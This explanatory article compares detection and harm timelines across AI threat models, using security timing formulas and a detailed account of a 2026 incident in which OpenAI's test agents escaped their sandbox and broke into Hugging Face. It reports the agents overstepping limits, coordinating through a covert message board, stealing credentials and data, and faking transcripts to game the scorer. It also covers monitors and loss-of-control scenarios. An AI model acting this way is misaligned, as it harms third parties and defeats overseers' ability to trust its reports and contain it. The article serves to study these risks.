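# Time to detect versus time to irreversible harm across AI threat models

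## How the gap between detection and irreversible harm is measured

Time to detect runs from the start of a dangerous process until somebody who can act recognises it. Time to irreversible harm runs from the same start until undoing the damage is impossible or impractical. Computer-security specialists have compared such times since the 1990s to judge whether a defence is good enough. People who study dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) now need to make the same comparison, often with worse data.

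According to SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a discussion question from a Singapore conference on AI, anyone assessing a catastrophic risk has to find out its warning signs, who should watch for them, how fast it might happen, and what recovery would cost. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes high velocity and being "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that mark a systemic risk.

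The answers depend heavily on the threat model, meaning the description of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and against what defences. Seven threat models span the range from sudden accidents to changes that take decades:

- An AI agent, which is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, escapes from the environment where its developer is testing it and acts on outside computers.
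- Attackers use AI to break into computer networks and steal from them or disable them.
- Somebody makes and releases a contagious pathogen with help from an AI model.
- A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can then run it on any sufficiently large set of computers.
- An AI system copies itself onto machines that its developer does not control and keeps running there.
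- A model in everyday use pursues harmful aims while appearing to work as intended.
- People and institutions hand so many decisions to AI systems that they gradually lose the ability to take them back.

### Four times on one clock

Every measurement starts from onset, the moment the harmful process begins. Four times then describe the race:

- T_O, the first trace, is the time from onset until evidence exists that someone could in principle observe.
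- T_D, the detection time, is the time from onset until someone able to act recognises the problem for what it is.
- M, the mitigation time, is the time from detection until measures that stop the process take effect.
- T_H is the time from onset until nobody can undo the harm at a bearable cost.

Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on day 0. On day 1, a server records a login from an unfamiliar address. An analyst sees the entry on day 3 but assumes it is a colleague on a business trip. On day 6, a second analyst notices that the same account is being used to read files its owner doesn't need, and raises the alarm. The company locks the intruder out on day 8. If it had not, the intruder would have sent the files abroad on day 10. Here T_O is 1, T_D is 6, M is 2 and T_H is 10. Day 3 does not count as detection, even though a competent person saw the evidence that day.

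The window, T_H minus T_O, is nine days in this example, the most time any defender could have had. The margin, T_H minus (T_D + M), is two days. Recognition took five of the other seven days, from the first trace to the alarm, and mitigation took two. Better reading of the log could have gained this company five days, while better sensors would have gained it at most one, the day before the login appeared in the log.

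Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. For incidents with both a known start of harm and a listed date in a database, the listed date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of delays ranged from 5 to 485 days. This delay is a rough stand-in for T_D. It may be too long, since a company may have known about a problem long before a journalist wrote about it. But the databases also omit incidents that nobody ever noticed, which have the longest detection times, and this pulls the median down.

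Analysts partly choose which point to treat as the onset of a threat. Chin splits each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, these are a model with the relevant capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death. The time to irreversible harm may be years if measured from the model's appearance, far longer than if measured from the release. Either starting point can be sensible, but all the times in a comparison have to be measured from the same stage.

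The boundary between detection and mitigation is also somewhat imprecise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe intervention as a sequence: detect, understand, decide, intervene. T_D covers the first two steps, and M covers the last two. They point out that the steps can overlap, because an automatic limit can act on a warning signal before anyone has worked out what is wrong. Such a limit brings the response close to T_O and skips most of the recognition delay, but it also acts on false alarms.

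### From the jewellery store to the timing condition

The condition for a successful response comes from the security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*. In a later account Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery store. Robbers smash the window, and the alarm notices within a second. The alarm then has to call the police, the police have to check the call and send a car, and the car has to get there. The robbers allow themselves two minutes. If the glass could hold out for longer than detection and reaction together, the store would be secure:

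P > D + R

P is protection time, how long the barrier holds, D is detection time and R is reaction time. Put in terms of the four times above, detection happens at T_D and the countermeasure takes effect at T_D + M. The response succeeds if that moment comes before T_H:

T_D + M < T_H

The two conditions have the same form, but P ends when the barrier fails, whereas T_H ends when the loss becomes permanent. That may be later, since police sometimes recover stolen jewellery.

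Schwartau sets protection time, P, to zero for the store because plate glass gives almost no protection, and to zero for computer networks because nobody can say how long their defences will hold. Exposure is then detection time plus reaction time, E = D + R, and the loss depends on how much a robber can take in that time. For a network with very good intrusion detection, Schwartau allows 10 seconds to detect an attack, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get into a position to act, and two minutes to fix the problem, for a total exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Detection accounts for 10 of those 550 seconds, so a perfect detector would hardly change the result. Schwartau calls reaction the most critical part of the scheme and says security practice completely overlooks it.

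In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) looked for real values of the three times and found few. In a public database of breaches up to 2016, 150 hacking and malware incidents had an exact discovery time, with a mean of 198 days. Only five had an exact figure for when the data left the victim's systems, and four of those also had a numerical discovery time. The sample is tiny and old, but in all four cases the data left before the victim discovered the breach, so the margin was negative.

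They then turned Schwartau's rule into a game. An attacker strikes at regular intervals t_A, and each attack needs time p to succeed. A defender checks the system at regular intervals t_D, needs time d to discover a successful attack, and needs time r to restore a safe state. Each side wants to control the system for as much of the time as possible, at the lowest cost. If the defender checks often enough (t_D no greater than t_A − p − d − r), the defender's share of the time is

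1 − (t_D/2 + d + r) / t_A

and protection time has dropped out of the formula. If checks are rare (t_D at least t_A + p + d + r), the share is

(t_A + 2p) / (2 t_D)

and detection and reaction time have dropped out instead.

In a hypothetical case, attacks come every 100 days, the protection time p is 5 days, the detection time d is 10 days and the response time r is 5 days. A defender who checks every 30 days controls the system 70% of the time. Doubling the protection time leaves that share unchanged, while halving the detection time raises it to 75%. A defender who checks every 150 days has control only 37% of the time. At that interval, faster detection or response makes no difference, but doubling the protection time raises the share to 40%.

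The game suits a website that its owner can restore from a backup. It is a poor model of irreversible harm, because every successful reset in the game returns the system to a safe state and play continues. Nobody can reset a pathogen that has spread around the world, so for harms like that a defender needs to know the chance of stopping the first attack in time.

### When the times are uncertain

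Nobody knows T_D or T_H in advance, so the condition becomes a statement about probability. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on defensive security, works out a simple version. Let harm arrive at random at a constant rate a, so that the mean time to harm is 1/a, and let detection arrive independently at a constant rate g, with mean 1/g. (Times with a constant rate follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution.) Let mitigation always take a fixed time m. Then

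chance of prevention = g/(a + g) × e^(−am)

Detection happens at time t with probability density g e^(−gt). Harm must then not occur before t + m, which has probability e^(−a(t + m)). Multiplying these and integrating over all t gives the formula, [g/(a + g)] e^(−am). The first factor, g/(a + g), is the probability that detection comes before harm, and the second, e^(−am), is the probability that harm then doesn't occur during the time m that mitigation takes.

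This example assumes a mean time to harm of 10 days, a mean detection time of 5 days and a mitigation time of 2 days. The table shows the result and how various improvements would change it.

| Mean time to harm | Mean detection time | Mitigation time | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 2 days | 55% |
| 10 days | 2.5 days | 2 days | 65% |
| 10 days | 5 days | 1 day | 60% |
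| 10 days | 2.5 days | 1 day | 72% |
| 10 days | instant | 2 days | 82% |
| 20 days | 5 days | 2 days | 72% |

This defender has an average margin of three days (10 − 5 − 2) but still loses 45% of the time. An assessment that compares only typical times will therefore be too optimistic.

Even instant detection prevents only 82% of harms, because in 18% of cases the harm occurs within the two days that mitigation takes. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a starker example, measured in seconds. If harm takes an average of 50 seconds and detection an average of 10, a defender prevents 83% of harms by acting at once, but only 46% if acting takes 30 seconds.

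Halving the detection time helps more than halving the mitigation time in the table only because detection is the slower of the two there. With a mean detection time of 2 days and a mean mitigation time of 5, 51% of harms are prevented; halving the detection time raises this to 55%, and halving the mitigation time raises it to 65%. Doubling the mean time to harm has the same effect as halving both detection and mitigation times, giving 72%. High reliability is hard to achieve by any of these changes. To prevent 95% of harms that take ten days on average, a defender would need to average about six hours to detect them and another six to stop them.

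### Where the model fails

A constant rate means that harm is as likely in the first hour as in any later hour, provided it has not happened yet. But many processes have a minimum duration. A thief needs time to transfer a large file over the network, and an epidemic needs several rounds of infection to grow. If harm in the example always took exactly ten days, the chance of prevention would be 80% instead of 55%, and instant detection would make prevention certain. So the percentages in the table are much more useful as a guide to which improvement matters than as forecasts.

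The paper also explicitly makes the strong assumption that time to harm and time to detection are independent. Skilled attackers tend to do damage faster and stay hidden longer, which makes the two times negatively correlated. For example, half of all attackers might be skilled, with a mean of 5 days to harm and 8 to detection, and the rest clumsy, with 15 days to harm and 2 to detection. The overall means are still 10 days to harm and 5 to detection, and the overall chance of prevention falls only from 55% to between 51% and 52%. But a defender stops 77% of the clumsy attackers and 26% of the skilled ones, who probably do most of the harm.

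Attackers also adapt, but the formula treats both rates as fixed. An attacker who learns that the night shift responds slowly will strike at night, and one who knows which signals trigger the alarm will avoid producing them. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* states that a race between random clocks is not a strategic equilibrium, since defining one would require each side's options, information and payoffs. Farhang and Grossklags let both sides choose how often to move, but they hold p, d and r fixed and leave out attacks that the defender never discovers.

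The formula also assumes that mitigation works once it is complete and causes no harm itself. If a fix works 90% of the time and there is no second chance, the 55% falls to 49%. An emergency shutdown that cuts off a hospital causes harm that the calculation leaves out.

Finally, some harm accumulates and has no single moment of arrival. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, consider an AI system that takes N actions, each with a small independent probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss. The chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand actions is 63%, even though each action looked safe. Checking actions one at a time would not reveal the problem, and there is no obvious onset from which to measure time. Slow social change raises a further difficulty because a society may pass a tipping point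 that no single act caused ("Gradual loss of human influence").

### Degrees of irreversibility

T_H depends on a judgement about what cost of reversal is bearable. Shu and Wei define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. For example, a government can be legally able to repeal a decision to run its benefits system on AI but unable to afford the staff to replace the AI.

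The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly or impossible". Its section on the subject covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, but not passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. Experts disagree sharply about how likely the severe scenarios are. Some consider human extinction plausible. Among those who do not, some argue that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. The monitoring argument holds only if the time needed to detect and stop the behaviour (T_D + M) is shorter than the time to irreversible harm (T_H).

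According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the purpose of preparation depends on whether recovery would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be extremely costly, a government needs a response plan that includes ways to achieve containment (stopping a process from spreading or continuing, before anyone removes its cause). If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless and all the work has to be done beforehand. Preparation can also move the boundary between the two cases. A country with reserves of food and medicine can bear an emergency shutdown that would ruin an unprepared one, so preparation pushes T_H later without changing the AI system.

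Official definitions disagree on whether loss of control is irreversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research found that the EU's code of practice does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report's definition suggests there is no clear way to regain control. They propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Analysts who use different definitions can therefore assign very different values of T_H to the same incident.

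Observation alone cannot show that a loss is irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a society that has failed to recover for twenty years may still recover, so anyone who calls a loss irreversible must explain what has eliminated the routes to recovery. Extinction is the exception, because no institution can repair it.

Harm can also become irreversible before anyone is hurt. Once a thief has copied a model's weights to unknown places, the owner cannot recall them, whatever the thief later does. California's advanced AI law, SB 53, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises this design because the developer may see the theft but never see the harm, which happens on somebody else's systems. It proposes raising the alarm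 before harm is confirmed when three conditions are all met: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to harm and its result. A rule that requires injury first puts official recognition after T_H, so the margin is negative.

Stix and colleagues apply a related idea to whole societies. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. A society can be in this state without any visible sign of trouble. They think people could still prevent disaster through monitoring, limits on use and emergency plans. But after the trigger, people may have much less time to act than they had beforehand to reduce the systems' access.

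### When the window is zero

In some cases the first trace of a problem is the irreversible harm itself, so T_O equals T_H and the window is zero. Only prevention can help in these cases, because even instant detection and response would come too late.

One way to prevent such harm is to delay the dangerous step. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an AI agent that writes software for its developer and may be secretly working against it. Shutting the agent down after catching it may be too late, because its harmful code may already be running in a product. The paper therefore proposes holding all of the agent's code for review before it can join the shared codebase and reach anything that matters. The review adds protection time in Schwartau's sense, because the code cannot cause harm through that route until it has been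 checked. Some bad code will pass the review anyway, so the paper also proposes a quarantine. The developer traces everything the agent has contributed since its last clean check and pulls it from every product until someone has examined it again. Quarantine works only if the code has not yet done permanent damage, so it still depends on detecting the problem in time, which the review was meant to make unnecessary.

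A gate of this kind requires someone who controls the step in question, as a developer controls its own codebase. Nobody controls every laboratory or rented computer. For such cases, Gruetzemacher proposes hardening the surroundings in advance, for example by giving energy infrastructure physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate, so that a loss of control that would have been irreversible becomes extremely costly instead. This creates some time to respond, but it may be short because some losses of control could run faster than human decisions. In those cases, the shutdown has to start before people can meet to discuss it.

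## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had neither ordered nor expected this. Both companies later published timelines, often precise to the minute, so this is a rare case in which both the detection and the harm can be dated.

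The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that keep its public models from hacking. The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted itself. Two models took part. Most of the activity came from an experimental research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, played a smaller role.

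Evidence about what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes from the company itself, mainly from the technical report it published on August 26 and a shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside researchers studied how the agents behaved, but their work did not cover OpenAI's detection and response.

### Early signs, May 12 to July 7

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a file that it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but by the next day others had found notes of this kind and were adding their own, and the package store gradually became a message board. (The earliest trace that OpenAI has confirmed is older still: an agent wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20.)

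On May 26, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain in either of its August accounts what this team concluded or whom it told. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

A month later, on June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

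Agent activity continued for another week, until the traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the compromised system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. A rebuilt Artifactory was running by 01:16 the next morning. OpenAI told the vendor about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

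The repair was quick, but it fixed the flaw in the service without changing the model's behaviour. The research model had been training during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for improvised communication and for probing their surroundings. The rebuild wiped the old messages but could not change what the model had learned, and the same model went back into the same test.

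### From renewed internet access to the breach

At 00:06 on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. The table covers the rest of the incident from that moment.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Days since July 8, 00:06 |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 16:01 | Agents set up a new message board | 0.7 |
| July 10, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it found exposed on the internet | 2.4 |
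| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up internal secrets | 3.2 |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 3.7 |
| July 12, 17:28 | A 731-megabyte private dataset arrives in OpenAI's environment | 4.7 |
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 5.0 |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action of the intrusion | 5.6 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly | about 8 |
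| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | 11.5 |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs | 11.7 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | about 12 |

Agents took more than three days after reaching the open internet to obtain the first Hugging Face secrets. They spent part of that time taking over another customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, to use as a base. After they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server, they gained administrator access in several of the company's clusters (groups of servers managed together) in less than 13 hours. Most of the time when the attack would have been easy to stop had therefore passed before Hugging Face had anything to notice.

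Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

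Many of these agents had drawn tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had found a way to calculate the "flag", the data that serves as proof of a successful exploit. However, they had inferred from a published paper about the test that a scorer would also check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about this scorer, and less for the answers. OpenAI's first public statement had given a different motive. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so a calculated flag would have passed.

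Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope or unethical and then joined it anyway, so anyone reading that reasoning at the time would have had ample warning. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% took part, although a few refused.

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset also showed clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of which appeared to the researchers to be small tests. In every case that the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. If they refer to the same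 records, a monitor that relies on transcripts is less dependable than OpenAI's account implies.

The researchers had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. They found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The figures for agents and messages are probably sound because they come from counting records, but the findings about motives are less certain.

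### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model system to sort security signals and pick out the serious ones. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the intrusion when this system connected several signals. Staff then closed the flaws, revoked stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. The company has not said exactly when it first recognized the intrusion, but the last recovered action, at 14:14 on July 13, came after staff had cut off network access. Detection and mitigation together therefore took at most 58 hours from the first disclosure of secrets.

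Detection could have been faster. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's longer report by the IT company noze, says that several layers of the security system produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or connected them in time. July 11 and 12 fell on a weekend. Hugging Face later announced improvements, including an alert that reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

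The volume of activity was part of the difficulty. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which the company published on July 27, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Most achieved nothing, and the successful ones were hidden among them. By noze's breakdown, 7,677 actions, or 44%, fell on July 11. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each of that day's actions would have needed about 21 hours to review them.

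Hugging Face staff recovered most of this record from logs that the agents had left on the application at Modal, and they used AI to analyse it. They first tried Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because the safety filters treated the study of an attack like an attack. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets that the company found after decoding the agents' traffic. Without the decoding, it would not have known to replace the others.

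The defenders were also lucky. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process unexpectedly ended these runs. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so the 58 hours do not prove that the company could have stopped a full-strength attack that quickly.

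### From disclosure to the last shutdown

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and also reported it to law enforcement (for legal reporting deadlines, see "How quickly companies and governments can respond"). It described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model the agents used. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

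On July 19 at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The alert had no visible connection to Hugging Face. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research network, and they continued their activity there while staff investigated. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the test runs, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of the machine running Artifactory. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved its assigned task.

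Overnight, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 message-board repositories. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. This was how OpenAI discovered that the two investigations concerned the same incident, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The address of OpenAI's Artifactory server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, and each company had held part of the evidence for days.

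OpenAI first disclosed the incident on July 21, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This is true of the July 19 alert, but the statement did not mention the observation in late May, the alert on June 27 or the takeover that staff found on July 5, so outsiders could not judge how many chances the company had missed. At the end of July, the unanswered questions listed in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still included when OpenAI had realised its role.

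Full containment took much longer than stopping the first runs. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs on July 20. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family and had locked away the weights. On July 25 the company ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, a little-used one that the earlier sweep had missed. Mitigation time is therefore five and a half hours if it ends when staff began to stop the runs, or ten days if it ends when the last known copy was shut down.

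The missed checkpoint did no reported harm, and it was on OpenAI's own computers, where staff could eventually find it. Such a search would be far harder if a model had copied its weights elsewhere ("AI systems that copy themselves outside human control"), but OpenAI's report does not describe that happening.

### Where the 69 days went

Attribution came on July 20, 69 days after the first message on May 12. Three kinds of delay account for nearly all of that time: no signal reached anyone, people saw a signal but misjudged it, or people understood enough to be concerned but the information did not reach those who could act on it.

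| Period | Days | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to May 26 | 14 | No signal: the notes sat in Artifactory, where nobody was looking for them |
| May 26 to June 27 | 32 | Not escalated: a team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| June 27 to July 5 | 8 | Not understood: responders explained the alert and let the run continue |
| July 5 to July 8 | 3 | Response: staff repaired Artifactory and restarted the tests |
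| July 8 to July 19 | 11 | No signal: OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert about the new activity |
| July 19 to July 20 | 1 | Investigation |

The boundaries between categories involve some judgement. OpenAI says that in early July it did not yet understand what the message board meant for safety. If the team in May did not understand it either, the 32 days belong with the misunderstood signals. But that team could see that the internet access broke the rules, which was reason enough to tell someone responsible for containment. The 11 days in July also include a signal from outside OpenAI. On July 16, Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI was first concerned about its own data.

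Better sensors could have shortened only the 25 days without a signal, because somebody at OpenAI already had evidence during the other 40. In late May, there was no duty to report and no one to report to. On June 27, the responders knew a good deal about what the agents were doing, but they had no rule that agents breaking out of their limits was reason enough to stop a test.

The time to detect also depends on when the incident is taken to have started. OpenAI took 55 days to attribute the activity if the count starts with the internet access in late May. If it starts with the renewed access on July 8, OpenAI took 11 days to get an alert and 12 to attribute the activity. The later start is supported by the rebuild of Artifactory, which had ended the first episode, and by OpenAI's lack of evidence that some of the internet activity in May was connected to the attack. The earlier start is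 supported by the fact that the model that led the attack had trained during the first episode and repeated its methods.

Agents were downloading private datasets on the morning of July 11, and OpenAI began to stop them on the evening of July 19, more than eight days too late. That delay is the same whether the first trace is dated to July 8 or late May, but the time available to prevent the loss changes. OpenAI had about three days counting from July 8, or more than six weeks counting from late May. Hugging Face had a few hours at most, because the first trace and the first loss on its systems fell on the same morning. Only OpenAI, which was running the test, had enough time to prevent the harm, and it was the last to find out what had happened.

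### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI maintains that several safeguards it uses for public products would have detected the incident, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but this shows little because hacking was the assigned task. A filter that flags the whole test can't distinguish an agent doing what it was asked from one that has left its sandbox. It would also prevent the test from measuring the agents' full ability.

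The standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its public models are more relevant. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, these cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some settings. Even a small remaining tendency could still lead to an attack, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single one found the credentials for Hugging Face and shared them with the rest. OpenAI also tested a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they take place, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it was tested on. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary.

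The most important claim for timing is OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The system includes monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if they took five and a half hours, as on July 19, more than 18 hours would remain before secrets were taken from the first Hugging Face server.

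That calculation is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but it rests on a replay of the incident. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the same incident is an easy test for them. The company has not published a false-alarm rate. Milder cheating is common in training, and staff who receive many alerts about it may start to dismiss them without investigating.

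There was also an early alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but people decided to carry on. The 30-minute rule addresses this by making stopping the default and having staff justify continuing. It would have required a pause on June 27 if the alert counted as severe, because the responders had established that the activity was real.

A pause is only useful if something changes before the restart. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July but resumed them within two days, and agents were back on the internet within hours. The company now intends to define who may approve a restart as well as who may stop a run. It has also gone further than it did in July. In late August, its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold while it checked its safeguards.

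### What could be undone

Much of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face replaced its credentials and rebuilt its servers, and OpenAI rebuilt the cluster that agents had taken over. Agents had also become able to change Hugging Face's source code, which could have spread the harm to its users. But a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software matched the expected versions.

Agents copied solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, from five private datasets, and also copied four private code repositories. Much of this ended up with OpenAI, a known and cooperative party that can delete it. But agents also placed some private data in public datasets on Hugging Face, some of it encrypted and some apparently not. Deleting those pages does not prove that nobody downloaded them first. For test solutions the harm is modest, since the worst likely result is less reliable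 tests. If the agents had copied and posted medical records in the same way, the harm would have become irreversible on July 11 or 12, days before OpenAI knew of it.

Stolen credentials fall in between, because an owner can cancel them only after learning of the theft. On July 13, agents stole a key from OpenAI's Artifactory and could use it to create administrator accounts. OpenAI did not notice, and six days later agents running on a different research model found the key among leftover files and used it to regain administrator access.

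The outcome also depended a lot on the goals the agents happened to have. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agents issued every potentially destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. By early on July 12 the agents had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, and they could still act there on the afternoon of July 13. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would have had about 33 hours to do it.

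## Cyberattacks carried out with AI

In most cyberattacks that involve AI, a person picks the target and wants something particular, such as money, secrets or a blackout. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were an exception, because nobody told them to do it. The AI may only polish an email, or it may carry out nearly the whole attack. Either way, the time the victim has to respond depends mostly on what the attacker wants.

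### What each stage leaves behind

An attack usually starts on one computer or account. The attacker exploits a software flaw, logs in with a stolen password or tricks an employee into installing malware, and then tries to reach valuable systems or data.

| Stage | What a defender could see | When the harm becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A login from an unfamiliar place, a new program on one computer | Rarely at this stage: a new computer and new passwords usually end the attack |
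| Spread | One account logging in to many machines, new administrator accounts | Rarely, but there is more to clean up with every machine |
| Theft | Bulk database queries, unusual outgoing traffic | When the copy leaves the network |
| Encryption | Unreadable files, a ransom note | When no usable backup remains |
| Sabotage | Equipment stopping or running outside its normal range | When something breaks that nobody can quickly replace |

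Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. A company with good backups can restore the files and may lose only a few days of work, so T_H is the moment when the last usable backup disappears, which can come well before or after the files become unreadable. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes groups that find a company's backups, in the cloud and on local systems, and systematically delete them. If they do this before encrypting anything, the harm is permanent before an ordinary employee notices a problem. A backup that nobody can alter, kept apart from the main network and its passwords, delays T_H.

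Backups don't help against theft. The owner can cancel a stolen password, but cannot make a competitor forget a design or take back a patient's medical history. A victim who pays the thief to delete the data has only the thief's promise that it will be deleted. For secrets that can't be cancelled, T_H is the moment the copy gets out, which can be very early. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in one intrusion in 2025, data began leaving within four minutes of the attacker's entry.

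Physical sabotage varies more in how long it takes to repair. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. If the attackers had destroyed large transformers, the repair could have taken a year or more, because manufacturers build them to order. In both cases, the first trace may be a control system doing something that no operator initiated.

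### How long intruders stay and how fast they move

Two of the main sources for these times, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, sell protection against the attacks they measure, so they benefit when readers are worried. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, investigates break-ins for clients, and its yearly M-Trends report draws on more than 500,000 hours of that work in 2025. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors its customers' computers. Neither has a random sample, because Mandiant mostly sees attacks serious enough for the victim to call in investigators, and CrowdStrike sees networks that run its products.

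Some of the numbers also need checking because they are reported inconsistently. CrowdStrike's press release for its Global Threat Report says that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, but the report's executive summary says that the number of vulnerabilities exploited before disclosure rose by 42% (CrowdStrike, 2026). Only the increase is plausible, since researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities every year and attackers exploit a small fraction of them.

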